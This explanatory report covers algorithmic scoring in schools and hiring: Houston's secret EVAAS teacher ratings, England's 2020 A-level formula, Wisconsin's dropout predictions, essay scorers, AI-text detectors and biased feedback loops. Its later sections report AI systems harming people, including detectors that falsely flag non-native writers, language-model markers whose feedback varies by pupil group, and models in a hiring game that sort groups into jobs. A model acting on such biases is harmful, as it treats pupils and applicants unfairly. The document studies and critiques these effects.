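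EVAAS divided each teacher's estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. A ratio below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories, "well below". About 2 per cent of exactly average teachers would be placed there by chance. The ratio also depends on how many pupils a teacher has, because more pupils generally means a smaller standard error. If two teachers both have an estimated effect of −0.15, but their standard errors are 0.10 and 0.05, their ratios are −1.5 and −3, and only the second teacher is rated "well below".

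Nobody in Houston could check these figures. SAS kept its code and formulas secret even from the district, which did not audit the results. The plaintiffs' expert, Rothstein, had far more access than any teacher and still could not reproduce a score. The district admitted that mistakes could occur but told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual teacher's score. To do so, it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores.

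In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed one of the teachers' four constitutional claims to proceed. That claim was procedural due process, which entitles public employees with a protected interest in their jobs to a fair chance to contest a dismissal. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case in which the federal government dismissed two air traffic controllers over a drug test after their urine samples had been destroyed. An appeals court ruled that the controllers were entitled to arrange their own tests of the samples. Smith reasoned that Houston's teachers were worse off, because a second laboratory can test the same urine, but no one could verify a teacher's score without the information SAS kept secret.

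The district argued that the Constitution did not allow teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but wrote that if a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy of using it for such decisions.

He ruled for the district on the other three claims. One was that the scores were so unreliable that using them was irrational. Courts require very little of a government on this point, and Rothstein himself had conceded that EVAAS scores correlate with teachers' effects on test results. The teachers also lost their vagueness claim and their equal protection claim, which alleged that the district had a policy of making principals adjust their classroom ratings to match the scores. The district denied having such a policy. If it had one, the ratings were no longer an independent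 check on the algorithm.

Smith had only allowed the due-process claim to go to trial, and he never found that any teacher's score was wrong. The district had stopped using EVAAS in 2016, and it settled in October 2017. According to Ravitch's reprint, the main term is that the district will not dismiss a teacher over a value-added score that the teacher cannot independently test or challenge. This would still allow a formula that teachers could check. The district also agreed to set up a panel to discuss teacher appraisal and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs, according to AFT, the union's national parent.

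Teachers who challenged the models' accuracy rather than their secrecy did badly in federal court. Florida rated some teachers on subjects they did not teach or on pupils they had never taught. A federal appeals court upheld the practice in 2015, reasoning that even a poor method can be rational. Education Week (2016) reports that Mark Taylor, a teacher in Tennessee, lost a bonus because of the results of one class. His other four classes were advanced and did not take the state's test. The judge ruled against him too, holding that teachers have no protected property interest in a bonus.

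### What checking a score would achieve

Under Smith's narrow definition, a score was accurate if SAS had followed its own rules, used the right data and run working software, whether or not the score measured good teaching. The right to check a score therefore protects teachers against errors like the one that affected 44 people in Washington, but not against noise, because correctly recalculating an unlucky score gives the same result.

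Even this limited right is hard to provide, because a Houston teacher's score depended on the results of pupils across Texas. To check it, the teacher would have needed both the code and confidential records on thousands of other people's children. It would be more practical for an independent auditor to rerun the whole calculation each year, with the power to correct individual scores. Teachers could check their own class lists and their pupils' past results, where many ordinary mistakes are likely to be.

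Disclosing how a model works also does not guarantee that anyone can explain its results. New York's officials could describe their model, but they could not tell McDonough why Lederman's score had dropped from 14 to 1. If the drop was due to chance, there was no further explanation to give. To report the scores honestly, the state would have had to give a wide margin of error for both and not rate her ineffective based on one year's score.

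### Did rating teachers raise achievement?

Washington's results were the best argument for the reforms. In a 2015 study, Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers just above and just below IMPACT's cutoffs. A threat of dismissal made low-rated teachers 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily, and those who stayed got better ratings the next year. The system also gave large pay rises to the teachers it rated highest, and their ratings improved too.

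The rest of the country did not see such gains. In a study first released in 2021, Joshua Bleiberg and colleagues compared states that introduced new evaluation systems at different times. The average effect on pupils' test scores was indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a gain as small as 0.015 standard deviations. They also found no improvement in high-school graduation or college enrolment, and little sign that stricter systems did better. The research organisation RAND reported in 2018 that a $575 million programme backed by the Gates Foundation had also failed to raise achievement overall. The programme had tried similar reforms in three districts and four groups of charter schools.

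One reason may be that few places acted on the ratings. In 2017 Matthew Kraft and Allison Gilmour looked at 24 states with new systems and found that in most of them, fewer than 1 per cent of teachers received the lowest rating, much as under the old systems. Washington also paid its best teachers far more and could recruit good replacements for those who left, which many rural districts cannot do. The null result is therefore evidence about the reforms as states carried them out, not about the accuracy of value-added scores. But it removes the main justification for accepting the scores' errors, which was that pupils would benefit.

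### Where districts still use the scores

Federal pressure ended in December 2015, when Congress passed the Every Student Succeeds Act, which barred the education secretary from dictating how states evaluate teachers. The National Council on Teacher Quality counted 43 states that required evaluations to include some measure of pupils' growth in 2015, and 30 in 2022. Many of these states use simpler measures than a value-added model, such as targets that a teacher and principal agree on at the start of the year. Florida made its state model optional for districts in 2017. New York repealed its requirement to use test results in 2024 and gave districts until the 2031–32 school year to adopt new systems.

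Tennessee and Pennsylvania were still using SAS's model in 2025, and in both states the results can count towards the evaluations of teachers in tested subjects. Texas's Teacher Incentive Allotment, which the legislature created in 2019 and expanded in 2025, pays districts thousands of dollars extra for each teacher they designate as outstanding. Districts must base the designation partly on pupils' growth, which they may measure with a value-added model.

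Errors do less harm when the scores decide bonuses instead of jobs, since a wrongly scored teacher loses only some extra pay. But teachers may have a weaker right to check the scores. Houston's teachers won on this issue because the Constitution protects a secure job as a kind of property. If other courts follow the Tennessee ruling that a bonus is not property, a teacher denied one because of a secret formula will have no constitutional right to see how the formula works.

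## Algorithms that grade students and predict their failure

England cancelled its 2020 exams because of the pandemic, including A-levels, which pupils take at 18 and on which universities base their offers. That summer, pupils were graded by a formula much like the value-added models used to rate teachers. A pupil's grade depended on how earlier pupils at the same school had done.

### England's A-level formula

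Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools for two things in each subject: the grade each pupil would most likely have got, and a ranking of the pupils from best to worst. The teachers' grades were generous. They would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that almost all the teachers it interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Ofqual therefore kept the rankings but, for most classes, replaced the grades. The calculation went roughly like this:

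1. Find the share of the school's pupils who reached each grade or better in the subject over the past three years.
2. Use a national table, which links results in GCSEs (the exams taken at 16) to A-level grades, to predict results for those past pupils and for the current ones.
3. Adjust the school's past results by the difference between the two predictions.
4. Give out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
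5. Shift the grade boundaries nationally to keep overall results close to a national prediction.

For grade $k$, the third step is

$$P_k = c_k + r(q_k - p_k)$$

where $c_k$ is the share of past pupils who got that grade or better, and $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the predictions for past and current pupils. The factor $r$ shrinks the adjustment if some pupils' GCSE results are missing.

Suppose a school enters 20 pupils a year for a subject, and nobody there has got an A* in three years. In GCSE results, all 60 past pupils were in the fifth tenth of the country from the top, as are 19 of this year's 20. The other pupil, Leila, is in the top tenth. Her teachers rank her first and expect an A*. In a sample table in Ofqual's report, 36.1 per cent of pupils in the top tenth get an A*, compared with 0.5 per cent in the fifth. Leila's presence therefore raises the predicted share of A*s by (36.1 − 0.5)/20,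 or 1.8 points. The same calculation for every grade, with no results missing, gives:

| Grade or better | Past pupils | Prediction for 2020 | Pupils out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 1.8% | 0 |
| A | 5% | 8.6% | 2 |
| B | 20% | 23.4% | 5 |
| C | 50% | 52.0% | 10 |
| D | 80% | 80.7% | 16 |
| E | 95% | 95.1% | 19 |

Leila gets an A because the formula predicts 0.36 of an A* for the class and awards one only if the prediction is at least 0.5. A second pupil with similar GCSE results would have raised the prediction to 0.71, enough for one A* between them. Leila's results raise the number of As from one to two, but the extra A goes to the pupil ranked second. The pupil ranked last fails, whatever grade the teachers predicted, because one in 20 past pupils failed.

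An A is a sensible forecast for Leila if her GCSE results are all that anyone knows about her, since about 42 per cent of pupils in the top tenth get exactly that grade. But her teachers knew much more, and she could have proved them right in an exam.

### Small classes and who gained

Past results are a poor guide for very small classes, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades there. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry, $n$, and the total entry over the earlier years, $m$:

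$$H = \frac{1}{0.5/n + 0.5/m}$$

Pupils got their teachers' grades if $H$ was below 5 and the formula's grades if it was above 15. In between, Ofqual blended the two. A school with 8 pupils that year and 24 over the previous three had an $H$ of 12, so its teachers' grades counted for 30 per cent of the blend. If a class stayed the same size each year, $H$ was one and a half times its number of pupils, so teachers' grades counted in full for classes of up to three pupils and not at all for classes of more than ten.

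Teachers' grades were generous, so using them for small classes helped subjects where such classes were common. Among pupils whose GCSE results were available, the share getting at least an A was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction in Latin and 17.5 in music, but only 0.4 in mathematics.

The rule probably also helped private schools, which tend to teach smaller groups. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensive schools and 0.3 at sixth-form and further-education colleges, which often teach large groups. But private schools started from a much higher level, so their relative gain was about 11 per cent, close to the 10 per cent at comprehensive schools and far above the gain at the colleges.

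The process lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' A-level grades, nearly always by one grade, and raised 2.2 per cent. Some pupils lost university places, even though the national share of grades at A or above was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019.

### Ofqual's equality analysis

Ofqual checked the formula for bias both before and after using it. In *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level*, Lee, Stringer and Zanini (2020) compared the grade gaps between groups in 2020 with those in 2018 and 2019, taking account of gender, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs and family background, and found no evidence of systematic bias against any disadvantaged group. The formula's grades kept these gaps closer to those of earlier years than the teachers' grades did.

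Which social class had its grades cut more depends on which grades are counted. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports larger cuts for better-off pupils at A and A*, and larger cuts for poorer pupils at lower grades. Schools Week's *Exams 2020* (2020) emphasises that poorer pupils had a greater drop in grades of C or above. Both sources measure cuts from the teachers' grades, so a larger cut could mean a harsher formula or more optimistic teachers.

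Lee and colleagues' comparison could detect a new inequality, but a formula that reproduced an old one would pass. It also compared group averages, which would not reveal Leila's problem. If the formula underrates the best pupils at weak schools and overrates some of their classmates, the average for poor pupils can stay unchanged.

Ofqual's accuracy tests had a similar gap because they assumed that the ranking of pupils was correct. In 51 of 55 subjects, the formula's grades for 2019 were within one grade of the real ones for over 90 per cent of pupils, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries. But if teachers ranked some pupils too low because of prejudice, the formula carried that error into the pupils' grades.

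Pupils received their grades on 13 August 2020, and protests began at once. Four days later Ofqual abandoned the formula and let pupils keep the higher of the formula's grade and their teachers' grade because, in Lee and colleagues' words, the approach "did not command public confidence". Ofqual never accepted that the formula was biased.

Ofqual's formula used real exam results, and for large classes the sample was adequate. It was a reasonable way to forecast how many As a school would get, but it should not have been used to grade individual students. It could not identify those who would have beaten the forecast, and they had no exam in which to do so before universities made their decisions.

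### Wisconsin's list of likely dropouts

From 2012, Wisconsin calculated the chance that each pupil in the middle grades would finish high school on time. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists the inputs as attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school, state test scores, the school attended, and demographic details including race and family income. The system labelled pupils "high risk" if their score out of 100 was below 78.5 by more than the margin of error, and about 11 per cent received that label.

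*We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (The Markup, 2023), in which two Black students respond to Wisconsin's system, says its predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) concludes from about 215,000 pupils' records that the system sorted pupils accurately. Both descriptions are defensible. Just under 70 per cent of "high risk" pupils graduated on time, so the label was usually wrong as a forecast of failure. But about 90 per cent of all pupils graduated on time, so high-risk pupils were around three times as likely as average not to.

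The findings on race are harder to reconcile. The Markup reported in April 2023, citing the department's own analysis, that the false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for White pupils. Perdomo and colleagues found a difference that appears to be in the opposite direction. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80 per cent, White pupils had scores of around 35 and non-White pupils around 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have helped these White pupils before the non-White pupils.

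An invented example shows how both can happen, using Wisconsin's approximate 2019–20 graduation rates of 94 per cent for White pupils and 75 per cent for Black pupils.

| Per 1,000 pupils | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 400 |
| Labelled high risk, but graduate | 35 | 240 |
| All who graduate | 940 | 750 |
| Share of graduates wrongly labelled | 4% | 32% |
| Share of labelled pupils who graduate | 70% | 60% |

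Black graduates are eight times as likely as White graduates to have been wrongly labeled as likely to drop out. Yet among pupils with that label, Black pupils are more likely to drop out than White pupils. The same conflict between error rates arose with hiring tools.

Whether false alarms or missed pupils matter more depends on how schools use the prediction. If flagged pupils get tutoring, a false alarm gives a pupil some unnecessary help, and missing a pupil who needs it is the more serious error. If the flag mainly leads teachers to expect failure, false alarms do more harm.

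### Did the warnings help?

Perdomo and colleagues used regression discontinuity to estimate the label's effect, comparing pupils just on either side of the cutoff. These pupils are almost identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff should be due to the label. Moving from "moderate" to "high risk" raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all.

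The researchers then tested whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data, including each pupil's marks, absences and race, and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income. Of the 11 per cent of pupils the first model scored lowest, 61 per cent graduated. For the second model, the figure was 68 per cent. The individual data added little because Wisconsin's schools are so segregated by income. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts.

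Perdomo and colleagues argue that the two lists are equally good for targeting help. If tutoring adds five percentage points to any pupil's chance of graduating, it helps a pupil with a 68 per cent chance as much as one with a 61 per cent chance. Their argument depends largely on that assumption. If tutoring instead rescues one in five of those who would otherwise drop out, it would prevent 7.8 dropouts for every 100 pupils chosen from the individual list and 6.4 for every 100 chosen from the school list. The school list also misses struggling pupils in good schools. It is still much cheaper, though, and can be used to direct money to things that individual scores can't, such as smaller classes.

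*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what help pupils received. These omissions made it hard to find out what works. On 12 October 2023 the department removed the scores from its dashboards while it considered the system's future.

Whether a student graduated is fairly easy to verify, so Wisconsin's labels were sound, and its sample was very large. The scores still needed recalibrating by race. The larger problem was again how the scores were used, since a list of struggling students achieves little unless someone has the time and money to help them.

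Colleges use similar systems, and the historical data can cause problems there too. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested fairness corrections on a vendor's system at a public college. The system consistently predicted the highest success for international students because earlier international students had usually completed their courses. An international student who is struggling may therefore never appear on an adviser's list. The corrections change which students are on the list, but they don't give the adviser more appointments.

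### Essay-scoring software

Software has marked essays in large tests since the late 1990s. A traditional system, such as e-rater from the American testing company ETS, measures features of an essay, including its length, grammatical errors and vocabulary. It learns how much weight to give each feature from the marks that human examiners gave past essays. Newer systems use a language model trained on the same kind of marks. If an examiner marked essays down because they disliked a dialect, either kind of system can learn to mark that dialect down too.

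Developers usually judge the result by its agreement with human markers, often using a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between the two marks}}{\text{average squared difference if the marks were paired at random}}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If the two averages are 0.5 and 2, kappa is 0.75. If the machine also takes half a mark off every essay by one-tenth of the pupils, the first average rises by about 0.1 × 0.5², or 0.025, and kappa falls only to about 0.74, a drop that hardly anyone would notice.

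In 2012 Brent Bridgeman and colleagues at ETS compared human and machine scores by group and found them very similar for most groups, with some notable exceptions. On the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for postgraduate study, e-rater tended to score essays from mainland China higher than human examiners did, and essays by African Americans lower.

Chaitanya Ramineni and David Williamson investigated the causes in 2018. Examiners seemed to apply rules with conditions, whereas e-rater added up weighted features. An examiner may refuse a high mark to an essay that barely answers the question, but in a weighted sum, length and vocabulary can make up for this. The writing teacher Les Perelman exploited this weakness with a program whose pompous nonsense got high marks from commercial scoring software.

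The features were thus imperfect proxies for good writing, as is the examiner's mark that the software predicts. ETS limited the harm by using e-rater to check a human score on that exam and sending the essay to another person when the two scores differed widely. A state that uses software alone to mark essays lacks this protection.

### Language models as markers

A general-purpose chatbot can mark an essay without being trained on examiners' marks. In 2024 Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score more than 13,000 essays by American pupils on a six-point scale. Its marks averaged nearly a point lower than the human raters', and the gap was about a quarter of a point wider for Asian American pupils, although the model was not given the pupils' race. The researchers could not explain this difference, and it does not show whether the human marks or GPT-4o's were fairer.

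When a model is trained specifically for grading, the number of examples seems to matter. In 2025 Shuchen Guo and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to score middle-school science answers and checked whether it treated pupils still learning English differently. They found no bias with around 1,000 or more answers from such pupils for each question, but signs of bias with around 200. The fault is in the sample and, unlike most faults in this field, has a simple remedy, which is to collect more answers from these pupils.

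Mei Tan and colleagues reported in 2026 that four language models, all released by 2024, gave different feedback on identical essays when the prompt described the writer differently. Pupils labelled by race, language background or disability often got more praise and less substantial criticism. The study examined comments, not marks, so it does not show that these pupils would get lower grades, but such feedback could leave them with less idea of how to improve.

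Removing these labels and the pupil's name is easy, and a school should do it. But dialect stays in the text, and an automated essay marker could penalise it, as other models did with tweets in African American English. Whether that is unfair depends on the purpose of the test. Dialect grammar is a legitimate reason to lose marks in a test of formal standard English, but not in a test of knowledge about photosynthesis.

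### Detectors and non-native writers

Once pupils could have a chatbot write their essays, schools bought software to catch them. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the $n$ words of a text the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{-1/n}$$

Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their writing has low perplexity. If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, the fourth root of 256. Replacing the last word, "good", with "glorious", which has a probability of 1/128, doubles the perplexity to 8. People writing in a second language often stick to common words, which makes their writing look machine-generated to a detector that relies on perplexity.

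In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays taken from a Chinese forum and written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61 per cent of these essays as AI-written, compared with about 5 per cent of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

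The two sets of essays also differed in other ways, including the writers' ages and the questions they answered, so a second experiment changed the vocabulary within each set. When ChatGPT rewrote the TOEFL essays with richer vocabulary, the rate at which detectors flagged them fell to 12 per cent. When it simplified the American essays, their rate rose to 57 per cent. Simple wording was therefore what triggered the detectors, and using a chatbot to enrich the vocabulary made the TOEFL essays look more human.

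Turnitin, whose detector was not among the seven, responded by testing it. The company reported false-positive rates of 1.4 per cent for people learning English and 1.3 per cent for native speakers in texts of at least 300 words. A company's test of its own product deserves some suspicion, but Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS reached a similar conclusion in 2024. They trained detectors on essays from the Graduate Record Examination, with native and non-native writers well represented. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native writers.

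Liang's result therefore applies to one generation of detectors, not to all AI detection. Those detectors looked for predictable writing, which is only a proxy for machine writing, and the ETS result suggests that a better sample can fix much of the problem. Other tools have improved as well. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on nearly 2,000 human passages and their AI-written counterparts. The best, Pangram, made almost no mistakes in either direction on longer passages, while the open-source detector wrongly flagged a large share of the human ones. They sorted the passages by genre, not by the writer's first language, so their figures do not show whether a small gap remains.

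Even a low error rate adds up. When Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023, it pointed out that it had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, and that a 1 per cent rate would have meant about 750 false accusations. For a student who hands in 40 essays during a degree, the chance of at least one false flag at that rate is

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

if the errors are independent. At 0.1 per cent it is about 4 per cent. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a detector that misreads someone's plain style once will probably misread it again. As with shared hiring software, the mistakes then pile up on a few people, and a teacher could easily take a student's repeated flags for proof of a habit.

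A teacher cannot tell from an AI detector's flag whether a student had a chatbot write the essay or only correct its grammar. Many non-native writers use chatbots to correct their grammar, and some universities allow it. A wrongly accused student can do little in defense beyond showing drafts and offering to discuss the essay in person.

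## How biased outputs change people and later data

Suppose a detector wrongly flags a student's essay, and the school records the student as a cheat. If a company trains its next detector on such records, the mistake becomes a training example of cheating. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's outputs shape the people or data it later learns from.

Biased outputs can create a feedback loop when people adopt the system's bias, when decisions based on those outputs determine which outcomes anyone gets to see, or when model-generated text and images enter the training data of later models. Researchers have demonstrated parts of all three loops in experiments and simulations, but hardly anyone has traced a bias through a complete loop in a system in ordinary use.

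### People who learn from a biased system

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. The researchers needed a task with right answers, so the main experiment tested judgements of emotion rather than of race or sex. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces in each were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but the participants said "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

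The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new sets as more sad. Fifty new people then did the task with the program. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the program's answer, and could change their own. Beforehand, they had said "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. While working with the program they averaged 56.3 per cent, and by the last of six blocks they had reached 61.4 per cent. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the program's answer to the same set, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying.

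This drift did not occur when participants saw other people's answers instead of the program's. Participants changed their minds in 11 per cent of disagreements with a person and 33 per cent of disagreements with the program. Some of the program's influence came from participants believing it was an AI. Those who thought it was another participant still drifted, but only to 55.3 per cent.

To find out why the program exaggerated the bias, the researchers retrained it on other labels with the same small excess of "more sad".

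| Labels | Correct labels | Excess of "more sad" in the labels | Excess in the program's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, slightly altered | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, slightly skewed | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

If the faces don't help predict the label, the best guess is always the slightly more common answer, as with the yes-or-no hiring rule. The original participants had also made most of their error early on, answering "more sad" 57 per cent of the time in the first block and 52 per cent afterwards. The program learned from all the blocks together, so it passed their early error on to people who had already got over their own.

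These numbers give a rough idea of when such a loop makes a bias grow. If training multiplies the bias in the labels by $m$, and people adopt a share $u$ of the program's bias, one round multiplies the original bias by

$$g = m \times u$$

A bias persists unchanged if $g$ is 1. In the face experiment $m$ was about 5 and $u$ about 0.4, so $g$ was about 2 and the bias doubled. With the cleanest labels $m$ would have been 1, and if $u$ had stayed about 0.4, the bias would have shrunk from 3 points to little more than 1. Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second program on the more biased answers, so we don't know whether the doubling would have continued.

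They also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85 per cent of the results showed white men. In an experiment, 100 people looked at six faces that differed in race and sex and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Among those who then looked at the generated pictures, the share of choices that went to the white man rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent. Among those who looked at abstract patterns instead, it went from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. Participants chose again straight after seeing the pictures, so the effect might fade within an hour.

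People learn from accurate software in the same way. In another task, participants estimated what share of moving dots was going to the right. An accurate program improved their own estimates about as much as a biased program distorted them, but participants reported much less influence from the biased program than from the accurate one.

### Errors that outlast the software

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants played doctors and diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells, going by which colour was more common. A simulated AI, which was switched off partway through, gave good advice except on samples with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones, where it was always wrong.

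In an experiment with 199 people, those working with the AI misjudged 35 per cent of these samples, compared with 6 per cent for those working alone. After the AI was removed, the first group still misjudged 18 per cent, against 5 per cent for the second. In another experiment with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37 to 33 per cent after the AI was removed. Participants also repeated the mistake on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never assessed. Those who had already worked with the AI classified an average of 3.7 out of five of these in the direction of its error, compared with 2.7 for those who had not.

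Noticing the AI's mistakes did little to protect people, since four in five in the last experiment had spotted them. Practising without the AI first didn't help either. Vicente and Matute had expected it to help people resist the bad advice later, but the error rate in this group rose from 7 to 37 per cent when the AI started advising them.

The participants were students and online volunteers, and the disease was imaginary. A little evidence comes from real clinics. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed their decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. The case supports the idea that professionals learn from software, but it did not involve prejudice against a group.

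### Human review as a safeguard

The usual safeguard against biased hiring software is human oversight, which the European Union's AI Act requires. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this arrangement on 528 people, who made 1,526 usable decisions about 16 occupations. For each decision, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Two of the men were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all with similar qualifications, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers set the AI's moderate bias to match the rates at which real resume-ranking models had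 favoured white candidates. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | Chance that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% |
| Always favour white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% |
| Always favour non-white candidates | 9% |

The 90 per cent figure makes the effect look larger than it was, because anyone who chose three of the four qualified men had to favour one group, and anyone who accepted both recommendations of a completely biased AI automatically favoured the group it recommended. White candidates' share of the interview places rose from about 50 to 63 per cent. Because the four men were about equally good, the recommendation may also have been the only reason to prefer one of them. But recruiters with many similar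 applications are often in the same position, and 13 points is a large shift for people who showed no racial preference in these jobs when they chose without the AI.

Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor followed them. They were about 45 points less likely to choose mostly white candidates when the AI always favoured non-white candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Some participants first took an Implicit Association Test, which is also used in workplace bias training. They chose candidates who didn't fit the job's racial stereotype about 13 points more often, but this is only a trend because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

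Warning people that an AI makes mistakes helps somewhat. In the first of their 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute divided 175 students into three groups. They told one group that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80 per cent were correct, and the third nothing about its accuracy. The groups misjudged 13, 20 and 29 per cent, respectively, of the samples on which the AI was always wrong. After the AI was removed, the figures were 7, 13 and 19 per cent, but the differences between the groups could have been due to chance. In a later experiment, people with the AI made more mistakes than people working alone, even after a warning.

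Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are inadequate. These experiments support that claim for rules that require only that a person be present. Having reviewers form their own view first isn't enough, because participants in the face experiment always did so and their judgments still drifted. Review might work better if reviewers regularly learned whether their decisions had been right, but none of the experiments tested this.

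An employer can at least measure how much its software's recommendations influence recruiters by hiding them on a random tenth of applications and comparing those decisions with the rest. The decisions made without recommendations would also be safer to train on. If an employer retrains the software on the choices of recruiters who have been following it, the training labels will contain the software's old bias.

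### Outcomes that nobody records

Software can perpetuate a mistake without changing anyone's mind, because an employer learns how well people do a job only by hiring them. Suppose 60 per cent of applicants from each of two groups, A and B, would do well. The employer has hired 100 members of A, of whom 60 did well, and five members of B, of whom two did. Its software recommends applicants only from groups with an estimated success rate of at least 50 per cent. The estimate for B is 40 per cent, so the employer hires nobody else from B, gets no new records about B, and the estimate never changes.

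Nobody in this example is prejudiced, but the smaller group is much more likely to be underestimated by chance. If the true success rate is 60 per cent, a group with five hires has about a 32 per cent chance of two or fewer successes, which would put its estimated rate below 50 per cent. For A, with 100 hires, the chance of an estimate below 50 per cent is about 2 per cent.

Overestimates of B get corrected. If all five had done well, the firm would have hired more members of B, and their results would have brought the estimate down towards 60 per cent. Only underestimates persist, so an estimate that was right on average at the start becomes too low on average. An accuracy check will not find the fault, because all the new records are about A, which the software predicts correctly.

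Predictive policing is the best-known parallel. A program sends officers to places with many recorded crimes, and the officers then record more crimes there. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated this in a simulation based on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The error in the hiring example only persists, but the error in a police program can grow if the program counts crimes without adjusting for the number of patrols.

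When one employer rejects good workers from group B, other employers can still hire them and find out that they are good. This is less likely if every employer's software makes the same mistakes. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a comparison of models from ten providers, links the models' correlated biases to unequal rates of exclusion across the job market. It also found that models with further training after pretraining were 3.6 per cent less likely to hire older workers than the same models before it.

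Language models can develop new social biases when they learn from their own decisions. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which models played a hiring game from psychology. In each of 40 rounds, the model filled a job with a member of one of four invented groups, such as the Tufa and the Weki, and was told whether the hire had succeeded. Every hire had a 90 per cent chance of success, whatever the group or the job.

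The researchers divided the jobs into four types, such as the type that includes doctors and the type that includes janitors, and measured how far the player had sorted the groups between them:

$$\text{SI} = 2 - \text{average of } H(p_g)$$

Here $p_g$ is the distribution of group $g$ over the four types, and $H$ is its entropy in bits, a measure of how evenly it is spread. The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly and 2 if each group does only one type of job. Random hiring scores 0.25, because 40 hires never come out perfectly even. People scored 0.84 and the leading models of the time averaged 1.39, with OpenAI's o3 at 1.83. The jobs each group ended up in varied from run to run, so the models were mostly not repeating a stereotype from their training data. Newer and larger models sorted the groups into separate jobs more, although they did better on a standard open test for prejudice.

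The players did no worse by sticking with whatever worked first, since all the groups were equally good. When the success rate was 10 per cent, most models tried more combinations and sorted the groups less. When the groups did differ, two of the models named the best group for a type of job only 26 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. Telling the models to be fair sometimes helped. Making diversity part of the score worked much better, and reduced sorting in nearly all of them to below the level of random hiring. Where groups differ in education or experience, such a rule can also lead to fewer successful hires.

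### Hiring people in order to learn

The way out of the trap is to hire some people partly for the information. One method adds a bonus to the estimate that depends on how uncertain it is. With an estimated success rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ past hires, the score could be

$$\hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where the second term is the standard error. In the example it gives B a score of 62 per cent, enough to pass the cutoff. If 12 of the next 20 hires from B do well, the estimate recovers and B no longer needs the bonus.

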